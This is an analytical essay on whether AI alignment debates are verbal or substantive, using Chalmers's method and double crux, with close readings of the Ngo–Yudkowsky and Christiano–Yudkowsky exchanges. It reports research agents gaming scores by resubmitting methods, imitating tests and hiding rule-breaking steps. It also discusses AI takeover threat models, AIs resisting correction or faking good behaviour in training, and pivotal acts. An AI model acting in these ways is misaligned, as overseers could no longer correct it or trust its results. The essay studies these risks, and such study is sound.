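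Not every dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation. Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (2017), argues that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Plunkett and Sundell say that they have mostly tried to show that particular disputes could be negotiations, and have rarely tried to prove that any of them is one. Anyone who says that a real argument about AI is a negotiation therefore needs some evidence from what the parties said, such as that they accepted each other's predictions but still objected to each other's wording.

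### Disagreements that new words cannot settle

Cohnitz's most serious objection concerns bedrock. He uses Chalmers's example of humans and Martians looking at two apples on a bare table. The humans count two objects, but the Martians count three because they count the two apples together as a further object. They could try to settle the dispute by saying that there are two human-objects and three Martian-objects. But suppose that each side has its own basic concept of existence and cannot acquire the other's. The humans will insist that the third object does not really exist, the Martians will insist that it does, and no new terminology will help them.

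By Chalmers's test, this looks like a substantive dispute that has reached bedrock. Cohnitz thinks the humans and Martians are still talking past each other, because they differ over a concept too basic for either side to notice or replace. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. In a shallow one, such as the disagreement about "billion", both sides can grasp both meanings and will stop arguing once someone points out the difference. Cohnitz complains that Chalmers is too lenient on philosophers. They mostly argue about fundamental things in fundamental words, so if a dispute counts as substantive whenever the two sides run out of other words for it, hardly any of their disputes could turn out to be verbal.

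Chalmers can answer that, on his view, running out of words to restate a dispute leaves open whether it is substantive. People then have to find out by other means whether they have reached bedrock or were arguing about words all along, and he admits that any claim to have reached bedrock is tentative. Cohnitz similarly admits that his tests cannot show that a given dispute about logic or existence is a deep conceptual disagreement. Anyone who thinks it is will need separate evidence.

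This problem probably affects arguments about alignment less than arguments about existence. Pessimists and moderates can learn each other's concepts of "hard", "aligned" and "race" in a few minutes if somebody explains them. Words such as "goal" and "intelligence" are more worrying, because two researchers might disagree about which imaginary machines have goals and be unable to explain why. But unlike the humans and Martians, they can stop using the word "goal" and ask what each machine would do if someone tried to switch it off. If their predictions differ, they disagree about how the machine works, and in some cases they could build it and find out.

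## Double crux: looking for the claim that would change both minds

Two people who mean the same thing by their words may still disagree about how hard alignment is, and it is often unclear what their disagreement depends on. Double crux is a method for finding out. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both.

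Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. According to the *double crux* reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, Duncan Sabien wrote up the method while he was a CFAR instructor, and another instructor, Eli Tyre, spent a lot of time developing it. In an essay for CFAR, Sabien complains that people who disagree tend to repeat their conclusions, decide the other person is stupid or biased, or agree to disagree, which keeps the peace but leaves the question open. His *Double Crux*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook, adds that people who want to win have a reason to hide what their beliefs rest on. For example, they may bury their real reason in a list of eleven and let the other side waste time on the rest. In double crux, each person instead says openly what would change their own mind.

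### The steps

Sabien's main example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. Suppose Rosa thinks they should and Tom thinks they should not. They would go through five steps:

1. **Find a disagreement.** Rosa and Tom hold opposite views, but two people could also start from different levels of confidence, such as 60 percent and 90 percent.
2. **Make it concrete.** They define their terms and pick a specific case, such as whether one local school should require uniforms next year.
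3. **Look for double cruxes.** Each of them lists their own cruxes, and they compare the lists. Rosa thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. Tom thinks this is wishful thinking, but says he would support uniforms if it were true. Rosa says she would drop the idea if it were false.
4. **Check it.** Each of them imagines finding out that the other is right about the crux, and asks whether they would really change their mind. Tom may realise that he would still object to the cost, in which case they have to keep looking.
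5. **Repeat.** If the claim about rich and poor students is too vague to test, they look for a more specific one beneath it, such as whether bullying over clothes falls after a school introduces uniforms.

The second step often exposes verbal disputes. Sabien says disagreements often dissolve once people remove the ambiguity, and counts this as a success. The handbook chapter also gives an example of agreement that was only verbal. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent of the CIA found that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report had meant probabilities ranging from 20 to 80 percent.

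Dan, a member of CFAR's staff, expects double crux to work best in cases like two housemates disagreeing about whether to have music at their dinner party. They will act on the answer, each is one of the other's best sources of information, and probably neither has worked out their reasons in detail. People arguing about AI risk have often worked theirs out already. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, have spent years doing so, so they have less to discover about their own views.

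### How it compares with Chalmers's test

Call the main claim A. A claim B is a double crux if

- one person believes B and the other believes not B, and
- both accept that if B then A, and that if not B then not A.

The two people then agree that A and B are either both true or both false, and only have to find out which. Sabien treats this agreement as the goal, even if nobody ever settles B, because the two people can now look for evidence together.

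A claim is a double crux only if it would change both people's minds. In a draft of *The Basic Double Crux Pattern*, Tyre describes a conversation about whether people should drink tea. Alex admits that learning that tea causes cancer would be a reason to say people shouldn't drink it. But if the other person also objects to caffeine, learning that tea doesn't cause cancer wouldn't change their mind, so the claim would be a crux only for Alex.

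This condition is almost the same as the one Chalmers uses in his method of elimination to decide whether one dispute is part of another. But he first bars the disputed word, and he excludes claims that bear on the dispute only because of what that word means. Double crux advises people to define their terms but has neither of these rules, so a double crux can itself be a verbal disagreement.

Suppose Mina says that a chatbot is aligned and Paul says that it is not. They agree that it does whatever its users ask, including things its developers would hate. Mina thinks that any AI that does what its users ask is aligned, and Paul disagrees. Each would change their mind about the chatbot if they changed their mind about this claim, so the claim is a double crux. But they could argue about it without learning anything about the chatbot. Under Chalmers's rules they could not state the claim,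 because it contains the word "aligned".

Chalmers admits that even his test can find a substantive shared crux in a wholly verbal dispute. Ana called alignment hard because she was thinking of a race, and Ben called it not hard because he was thinking of careful effort. Suppose they also disagree about whether experiments on weak AIs give misleading results about strong ones. Ana thinks they do, but if she changed her mind, she would expect even rushed developers to succeed and would stop calling alignment hard. Ben thinks they don't, but if he changed his mind, he would expect even careful developers to fail and would start calling it hard. The claim about experiments is therefore a double crux, even though their dispute came entirely from using "hard" in two senses. Chalmers thinks such cases are uncommon and do little harm, since people still end up discussing something real.

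### Are double cruxes rare?

In 2017, a critic argued on LessWrong that double cruxes are rare on questions where reasonable people differ, because beliefs on such questions usually rest on many partial reasons. An atheist who stopped being persuaded by the argument from evil would probably still doubt that God exists, and a believer who accepted it might still believe for other reasons. The argument would not be a crux for either person, even if it was the one they disagreed about most.

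A claim can also be a crux for only one side. The critic had a bet with Carl Shulman, another researcher, on whether MIRI was doing good research. The critic expected to think much better of MIRI if Shulman won, but saw that Shulman could lose and still think well of it for other reasons.

The critic also pointed out that a real crux limits how confident someone can be. If A is false whenever B is false, then A cannot be more probable than B:

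P(A) ≤ P(B).

Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a tax rise would be bad, and says the crux is whether it would cause a recession, which they think is 60 percent likely. These beliefs are inconsistent. Calling the recession the crux implies that the tax rise would not be bad without one, so they can be at most 60 percent sure that it would be bad. The critic offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes people name would be inconsistent in this way, because these are just strong reasons.

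The critic worried that the method could even make people's judgement worse. Good thinkers usually weigh many reasons, so someone who finds that a contested belief depends on a single claim should suspect that they are giving that claim too much weight. Double crux instead encourages two people to focus on the claim, and they may end up agreeing while both ignore better evidence. The critic preferred the approach of good philosophers, who list the strongest considerations on each side, rank them by how much they could change anyone's confidence, and discuss them in that order.

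In one of several replies from CFAR's instructors, Tyre agreed with much of the criticism but thought that a person's many reasons for a belief often depend on one background assumption. For example, someone may believe that objects near them fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in science. All of these reasons would become irrelevant if that person turned out to be on the Moon. Tyre had seen something similar in a conversation about open borders, where one person was amazed to learn that the other expected hardly any more people to immigrate. This reply is promising for arguments about AI, since a pessimist's many reasons for worry might all depend on the assumption, for example, that AI will improve very suddenly.

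Sabien replied that most people do not weigh their reasons as carefully as the critic supposed. They often believe something mainly for one reason, he said, and add the others later to justify it. Dan, however, thought that a typical belief has many cruxes. The critic took this difference as a sign that CFAR had no settled idea of what it was teaching.

Another reply is that looking for a double crux helps even if nobody finds one. In the handbook chapter, Sabien says that people who run out of time, or who settle B and find that they still disagree about A, will at least understand each other better. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre partly agrees with the common view that the habits behind the method, such as curiosity and checking that you have understood, matter more than the method itself. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre attributes about 60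 percent of the method's power to being specific, and describes sometimes writing down all the key considerations and taking them one at a time instead. That is close to what the critic recommended. But if most of the benefit comes from these habits, people could adopt them without looking for a double crux.

### Evidence that the method works

The handbook chapter says that the method "has yet to receive formal study", and most of the evidence is reports from people who teach it. CFAR did collect ratings from 124 workshop participants, who had about 20 minutes to try the method in pairs, with staff on hand to help. On average, they rated the value of their conversations 7.8 out of 10, and 49 percent said they had found a double crux. Those who found one gave an average rating of 8.1, and the rest gave 7.6. This fits the view that the search is useful in itself, but suggests that finding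 a double crux adds little. There was no comparison group, and the participants had chosen to attend the workshop.

CFAR also ran an informal comparison at one workshop. Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien talked with the other half about how arguments go wrong and what good ones are like. Sabien reported that the people who learned double crux were noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But nobody had told the others to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, and this alone may explain the difference.

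Reports of how often people find a double crux vary widely. Some instructors said they always found one when they looked, though it could take more than five hours. About half the workshop participants found one in 20 minutes. In the comments under the handbook chapter, a defender of the method guessed that perhaps a third of beliefs rest on a single crucial reason. If the two people's beliefs were independent, both would have a crux about one time in nine, and the two cruxes would still have to match. The defender accepted about 5 percent as a fair estimate for a genuine double crux. The gap between these figures may be partly verbal, since participants decided for themselves what counted as a double crux.

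Published examples are scarce. In *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017), Sarah Constantin described disagreeing with a man named John about whether projects to improve people's thinking in their community were making progress. They both considered this question the key to their wider disagreement and called it their double crux, but they did not resolve it. The LessWrong critic doubted that it met the formal condition, because Constantin might accept that one project was going well and still think the community was producing too little. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* observed that the method had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR, possibly because it is hard to learn without a teacher and many examples.

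*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that draws on double crux, using 620 exam questions on which two strong language models disagreed. The models either debated from fixed positions or looked together for the source of their disagreement, in which case they could change their answers. A weaker model then judged the answers. It was right 62.1 percent of the time after the cooperative discussion and 49.2 percent after the debate. But it was right 57 percent of the time when it read separate arguments from the two models, so much of the gap came from debate doing badly. The cooperating models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their answer, even when it was wrong. People who use double crux could also mistake agreement for success when their shared answer is wrong.

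*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name their cruxes in advance. It had models make repeated forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and recorded the factual questions on which the forecasts took different sides. The questions that models had named beforehand matched these less often than chance would predict, even though, for the basketball games, the models had read all the reports that the forecasts were based on. People may know their own reasons better than these models did, but the result is a reason not to take anyone's list of cruxes at face value. It also supports the fourth step of double crux, in which people check whether a claim would really change their minds.

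### Cruxes that come in degrees

The formal condition treats people as either believing or disbelieving A, but most people in the alignment debate give probabilities, so it is unclear what counts as changing one's mind. If any change in probability counts, every relevant reason is a crux. If only crossing 50 percent counts, a move from 49 to 51 percent qualifies, but a far more important move from 99 to 51 percent does not.

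It makes more sense to ask how far someone's probability for A would move if they learned whether B was true. For anyone with consistent beliefs,

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

The strict condition is the extreme case, where A is certain if B is true and impossible if B is false, so P(A) equals P(B). Few people think the truth of any single claim about AI determines whether there will be a catastrophe.

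Suppose a pessimist is 90 percent sure that AI will improve very suddenly. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent if it does and 60 percent if it does not. Her overall estimate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or about 92 percent. A moderate thinks a sudden improvement is only 20 percent likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it happens and 10 percent if it does not. The moderate's overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 18 percent.

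If they learned that AI would improve gradually, the pessimist's probability of catastrophe would fall from 92 to 60 percent, and the moderate's from 18 to 10 percent. The pessimist's change is large, but she would still think catastrophe more likely than not, so on the strict definition the claim is not a crux for her. The two would still be 50 points apart, down from 74, and would have to look for other claims to explain the rest of their disagreement. Forecasters have since developed a numerical measure of how much of a disagreement a crux explains.

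*CruxBench* (2026) measures how much of a crux a question is by using prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. Language models suggest questions whose answers should affect a market, and a separate AI agent finds each answer and when it became known. The score depends on how much the market's probability moved at that point. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits, only slightly above the 0.007 of a baseline that picks the time at random.

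## Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021: which AI has to be aligned, and for what task

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent two long sessions on the chat service Discord trying to work out why they disagreed about alignment, with Nate Soares moderating. Yudkowsky opened by saying he thought alignment was extremely difficult. Ngo agreed that humans would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs, but doubted that they would have to, because at some point AIs would be doing most of the work. He then asked which AIs Yudkowsky had in mind.

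### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky answered that one of the first groups to build AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this task a pivotal act. At best, he said, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had AGI and could decide not to make it lethally powerful. After that, too many groups would have code that would destroy the world once somebody turned up its intelligence. He argued that a pivotal act has to be something people can't do without a very powerful AI, because otherwise they could do it now.

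Yudkowsky's standard illustration is an AI that builds self-replicating microscopic machines and uses them to melt every GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs on. He used this example to convey how powerful the AI would have to be, but he did not plan to do it. He had a different act in mind, which he thought it would be easier to align an AI to perform. The alignment goal is modest compared with the power required, since the AI only has to perform one act without killing everybody and does not need to share human values in general.

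Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, in which an AI would make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be even more dangerous, because an AI that designs tiny machines could perhaps avoid thinking about most dangerous subjects, but one that solves alignment would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He said that if developers could align an AI well enough for that, they should first use a lower level of alignment to do something else.

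After a quarter of an hour, Ngo said that this seemed like a crux for him. Later in the session, Yudkowsky said that many people are optimistic because they think less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world, and that this was a big crux for him too. By their own account, then, they had found something close to a double crux. Ngo also complained that discussing the problem in terms of pivotal acts assumes doom by default, an objection Paul Christiano later developed, but he agreed to use that framing.

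### What remains without the word "hard"

If nobody may say that alignment is hard, Ngo and Yudkowsky turn out to agree about a good deal:

- Humans would probably fail to align an arbitrarily capable AI if they had to do it without help.
- It is possible in principle to build an AI with superhuman ability in mathematics and no goals in the outside world.
- GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, did not pursue goals in the way that humans do.
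- Humans evolved in conditions that made them pursue goals more than they otherwise would have.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI will be able to do enough research to save the world before it reaches the level at which an AI trained by ordinary methods would try to take over and could succeed. Ngo thought this order was plausible, in which case people could use the AI's research before they had to face the worst of the problem. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach the dangerous level first. They could both accept everything in the list and still disagree about this.

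Yudkowsky argued that very different tasks rely on the same underlying skills. He compared building an AI that is good at only one such task to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Anything that learns to drive a red car well can almost drive a blue one already, without being trained on blue cars. He thought mathematics, science and taking over the world are related in this way, and that people who don't know what these tasks have in common will overestimate how easily an AI could be good at only one of them.

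Ngo replied that ignorance can also mislead people in the other direction, because we tend to lump together human abilities when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any mind that could see could also hear. Ngo thought an AI acquires the abilities its training rewards. Human brains evolved to survive among rivals and hardly at all to do science, so an AI trained on science instead might match Einstein at physics and still be poor at seizing power.

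Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about pure mathematics. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof of one very hard theorem would somehow save the world, he could see a plausible way to survive. Developers could try to build an AI that memorised a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Science worried him more because humans have to judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. He thought an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be safer, but he knew of no pivotal act it could perform.

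Ngo then described an AI that could do experiments for a few hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to work for that long. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was a sensible precaution, but warned that the limit could fail if information about earlier events leaked into what the AI could still see.

### The textbook from the future

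In one sense, Yudkowsky thinks alignment is simple. He imagined someone receiving a textbook from 100 years in the future with all the simple, robust methods that work in practice. With its help, he said, people could build a safe superintelligence, or even one that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He compared these methods to the ReLU, a very simple function that makes neural networks easier to train. Researchers took decades to adopt it in place of a more complicated one.

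Yudkowsky therefore expects the solution to be hard to find in time, though he does not think it has to be complicated. A moderate who says that alignment probably has a simple solution would disagree with him only if they also thought that people would find it in time. When Ngo summarised him as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this was like lying down to die. He had said that they were not on course to be good enough, which people could still change.

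### Two meanings of "consequentialist"

Much of the second session was about the word "consequentialist". Yudkowsky uses it for any process that searches for actions that will bring about some outcome, not in its ethical sense. Ngo asked why an AI could not write plans for humans to carry out without being a consequentialist itself. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because any plan that works is a path to a particular outcome, no matter what produced the plan.

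Soares illustrated the point by comparing a plan that can change the course of history to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. The beam has to stay on target despite fog and mirrors, and humans scatter or redirect it when they shut the AI down or change its goals. In this analogy, developers are asking for a plan that can overcome almost every obstacle except their own interference. Yudkowsky liked the analogy and said it captured why a powerful planner would tend to resist correction.

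Part of this disagreement was verbal, and Chalmers's subscripts help separate that part from the rest. A system is consequentialist₁ if it produces plans that reliably lead to some outcome, and consequentialist₂ if it also chooses its words and actions to achieve goals of its own. Ngo's plan-writer would be consequentialist₁ but not consequentialist₂. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system was possible and would be noticeably less dangerous. Ngo drew nearly the same distinction in his written summary.

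They still disagreed about how much this difference improves safety. Yudkowsky pointed out that if someone gave the plan-writer a description of the real world as its hypothetical case and connected its output to something that could act, it would become the dangerous kind of system. Ngo hoped that training could produce an AI that spent 99 percent of its effort on the actual problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI able to design nanotechnology spent 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, they would die.

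### Has the dispute reached bedrock?

Each time Ngo asked what dangerous AIs had in common, Yudkowsky used a different but related term. He started with "agentic", then used "deep problem-solving patterns", then "consequentialism", and then "coherence", which roughly means not working at cross-purposes with oneself. He said he had no good way to explain the idea, and that people might need to work through exercises before they understood it. He cited the physicist Richard Feynman's example of students who had learned how reflection polarises light but did not realise that this applied to sunlight on the water outside.

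This looks like a bedrock dispute, in which people can't restate their disagreement in more basic terms, but it may instead be a clash of brute intuitions. Chalmers distinguishes the two. People whose intuitions clash may be unable to persuade each other even though they can still describe their disagreement in other words.

Ngo found such words a few months later, in a discussion of Raemon's essay *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022). The essay argued that an AI able to find a plan for curing cancer would probably be dangerous. Ngo replied with a list of tasks that could replace curing cancer in the argument, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to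 grant that it works for taking over the galaxy. He wanted to know why curing cancer belongs with the dangerous tasks.

He also suggested replacing "agency" with comparative advantage, so that an "agentic" AI is roughly one with a comparative advantage at tasks like taking over the world. On this reading, the disagreement is about the order in which AIs will become able to do various things. People can state it without using "agentic", "deep" or "consequentialist", so it has not reached bedrock. Ngo conceded that comparative advantage would matter less as AIs improved, because an AI could be much better at science than at taking over the world and still be able to take over the world easily.

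They could not so easily restate the reason for Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky thinks he sees a structure that other people miss, and Ngo thinks Yudkowsky trusts one big abstraction too much. Ngo could predict many of Yudkowsky's answers, and both could say what they expected particular machines to do, which suggests that Ngo did not lack Yudkowsky's concept. If he had, their disagreement would resemble Cohnitz's example of the humans and the Martians.

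Rohin Shah's review in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) supports this diagnosis. Shah strongly agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning, and that people will eventually build AIs that produce such plans. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thought precautions like Ngo's might work until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act. He wished the two had spent more time on whether an AI that isn't scary could improve alignment research, which he also considered a major crux.

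### Ngo's positive case

Yudkowsky had done most of the explaining, so on 25 September Ngo wrote up his own view. He pointed out that a program useless for almost everything else had mastered chess, which people once thought required general intelligence. Go, the video game StarCraft and the prediction of protein structures followed the same pattern. Ngo expected this to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

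Ngo also rejected Yudkowsky's sharp distinction between memorising shallow patterns and thinking deeply. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some of them from others, so one ability gradually turns into the other. He admitted that his view had been closer to Yudkowsky's before GPT-3 and its predecessors appeared. In a later interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), he said that even explicit reasoning is closely related to pattern matching.

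Pessimists often cite the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence for a sharp transition. Ngo thought that most of the gap comes from humans having bigger brains, a set of small adaptations that help them learn from each other, and a rich culture to learn from. AIs train on the products of human culture from the beginning, so he did not expect them to make a similar leap. He predicted that an AI trained only to answer questions would find it about as hard to act in the world as chimpanzees find it to do science. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, was not convinced, because she thought that predicting the world and influencing it are probably much more alike than chimpanzee life and science are.

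Ngo thought a catastrophe would most likely come from AIs that developers rewarded for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He thought such AIs were a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals arrives slowly and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky replied that setting a harder problem for an AI usually takes much less work than building an AI that can solve it.

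They also disagreed about how hard it would be for the United States and China to stop any other country from leading in AI. Ngo guessed it would take about as much effort as banning chemical and biological weapons did. Yudkowsky thought this was completely wrong because AI, unlike nerve gas, is very profitable. He expected the effort to be closer to that of the First World War, including military threats against former allies.

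By the end, Ngo thought AI risk was higher than he had before, but the conversation had hardly changed his mind about the crux he had named at the start. He found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected. He said he had become less optimistic because the measures he had listed would take more effort than governments seemed likely to make.

### Evidence from 2026

AI has now done several of the things that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed. In a comment on Ngo's write-up, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, so AI's success in mathematics does little by itself to show which of them was right.

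The kind of AI involved is more informative. In 2021, Yudkowsky imagined a narrow AI mathematician that relied on shallow patterns, and he suspected that just enlarging systems like GPT-3 would not lead to AGI. But in 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used general language models to solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone with Ngo's view can say that even fairly general AIs have become very good at mathematics without trying to take over the world. Someone with Yudkowsky's view can answer that such models also write software and do research, so the ability to do mathematics did come with other abilities.

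AIs have started to do alignment research as well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small language models, including deception and flattery of users. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, checked the score and tried again. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents never saw.

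The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the faults these ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that people choose the tests, AIs search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. In a separate comparison, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

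Whether this shows that an AI can do alignment research before it becomes dangerous depends on what "alignment research" means, and Ngo admitted in 2021 that he had not been very specific about it. Let research₁ mean reducing a fault that people can already measure, and research₂ mean finding out how to align an AI far more capable than its makers. AIs can now do some research₁. Yudkowsky's claim was about research that would change humanity's prospects, which probably means research₂. Chen and colleagues left out work that is hard to supervise, because the people judging such work could miss an AI's mistakes.

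AIs seem to be weaker when they have to choose or judge research without a score to guide them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The AIs were better at finding the directions people were pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. A proposal can be good without resembling human research, but experts who did not know which proposals came from AIs also rated the AI ones lower, especially on their chance of success. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper and proposed cheap follow-up experiments, and they were worse at judging their proposals than at making them.

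A moderate could take this as a sign of gradual progress. AIs already outdo experienced people at one part of alignment research, nothing terrible has happened, and their judgement may improve just as gradually. A pessimist could reply that research₂ consists mostly of judgement. If AIs that can devise good training methods still lack it, then S is higher than Ngo hoped, and AI is more likely to become dangerous before reaching it. The evidence fits both readings because it shows that AI has not reached S but gives little indication of where T is.

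Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded 2.4 percent for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Yudkowsky would expect this kind of behaviour from a strong search for high scores. But it is very different from wanting power over the world, and Ngo could point out that it was rare and that the monitors caught it, though nobody knows how much cheating they missed.

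The experiment also weakens one of Ngo's reasons for hope, that an AI might do research without much practice at acting in the world. These agents searched the web, wrote and ran code, and worked towards a goal for up to two days. They started a fresh session for each attempt, much like the AI with a short attention span that Ngo had described. But each agent kept a file of what it had tried and how well it had scored, and read it in later sessions. Yudkowsky had warned about information from the past getting through in this way, and the developers arranged it on purpose because it made the agents more useful. Even if developers can build a good researcher that does not pursue goals, they may not choose to.

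## Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022: first tries, experiments and charges of equivocation

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Two weeks later, Paul Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He accused Yudkowsky of equivocating, which means treating two different claims as if they were the same. If Christiano was right, part of the pessimists' case rests on an ambiguity, and clearing it up might bring the two sides closer together.

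### How Yudkowsky defines the problem

Yudkowsky's standard is an AI that carries out a pivotal act with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He does not ask for a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. In the same passage, he says that people will have solved alignment if there are any survivors.

These standards differ, since a method with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone would offer some hope of survivors but fail the 50 percent test. Yudkowsky doesn't think the difference matters much, because he expects nearly all of the work to go into getting the chance of extinction below near-certainty. He says anyone who managed that could probably get it below 5 percent with slightly more effort. A reader who expects the odds to improve gradually would need to know which standard he means.

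In a June 2022 comment under his reply, Christiano put the risk of losing control to AI closer to 20 percent than to 99.99 percent, and the risk of extinction a bit lower. In *My views on "doom"* (April 2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. So he thinks people will probably meet even the stricter of Yudkowsky's standards. The two men disagree widely about how likely the same outcome is, and no definition of "alignment" or "hard" will resolve that. But an ambiguity could still have led one of them to the wrong estimate.

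### What they agree about

Christiano agrees with many of Yudkowsky's alarming claims. He thinks AI systems could deliberately and permanently take power from humans, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that people may not agree about the danger until it is serious. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, possibly months. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge like this, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident. He also thinks many projects meant to help with alignment do not address its main difficulties.

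They agree on several technical points too. Training an AI to earn a reward does not generally make it want the reward. Above some level of ability, AIs with very different goals would all behave well in training to keep their influence, so good behaviour in training becomes weaker evidence about what an AI wants. Christiano also doubts that any reward signal exists that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise.

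Christiano shares some of Yudkowsky's worry about experiments. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the failures they encounter may not force them to solve it until it is too late. Christiano concludes that people will have to rely on careful reasoning more than they usually do.

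### One critical try, and what people can learn before it

Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time anyone runs an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. One of his examples is an AI that can design a self-replicating machine, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. He says people can study weaker AIs beforehand but cannot learn from a failure that kills them. He thinks most of the danger ultimately comes from this.

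Christiano says that Yudkowsky often slides between two claims:

- People have to get alignment right on the first critical try.
- People can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that.

Christiano agrees with the first claim and rejects the second. He says researchers can tell whether they are making progress, because they already have small-scale models of alignment failures and standards they cannot yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI. He thinks having one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, which can push ahead without solving it, but not so much harder for scientists.

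The second claim does not follow from the first. As Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, people sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising where less is at stake, as they did before the moon landing. He also notes that having only one try is not always frightening. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries. People should worry when they have only one try and a substantial chance of failing.

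Yudkowsky answered the charge at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in May 2026. He says he never claimed that people should ignore weaker AIs and work everything out from theory. He accuses people at AI companies and some safety groups of misunderstanding a simple warning because they don't want to hear it.

Under the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, posted quotations from Christiano and others, and commenters argued about whether these misrepresented Yudkowsky. One of his defenders said the question had always been whether people would learn *enough*, not whether they would learn anything. If Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, Bob does not answer her by saying that selling paintings brings in money. Another commenter pointed out that the 2022 text does say people can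 gather information from weaker AIs, but that many of its later points are extremely negative about how useful that information will be. This commenter called Christiano's version a mild exaggeration, or "25% strawman".

That seems about right. *AGI Ruin* does not contain the second claim, though a reader could easily think it makes a similar one. Since neither man believes the second claim, all they can argue about on that point is what Yudkowsky meant. But they still disagree about a third claim. Yudkowsky believes, and Christiano does not, that people will learn too little from weaker AIs to get the first critical try right. They can state this disagreement without the phrase "first critical try", so by Chalmers's test their dispute was at most partly verbal.

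### Which try is the critical one?

The phrase is also ambiguous in a way that neither man discussed in 2022. Carlsmith ties it to the first point at which AIs could disempower all humans if they tried, and describes four ways in which this could be true:

- A single AI could do it alone.
- A group of AIs could do it by coordinating.
- Several AIs could do it without coordinating, if they all grabbed for power at around the same time.
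- Several AIs could do it without coordinating, even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

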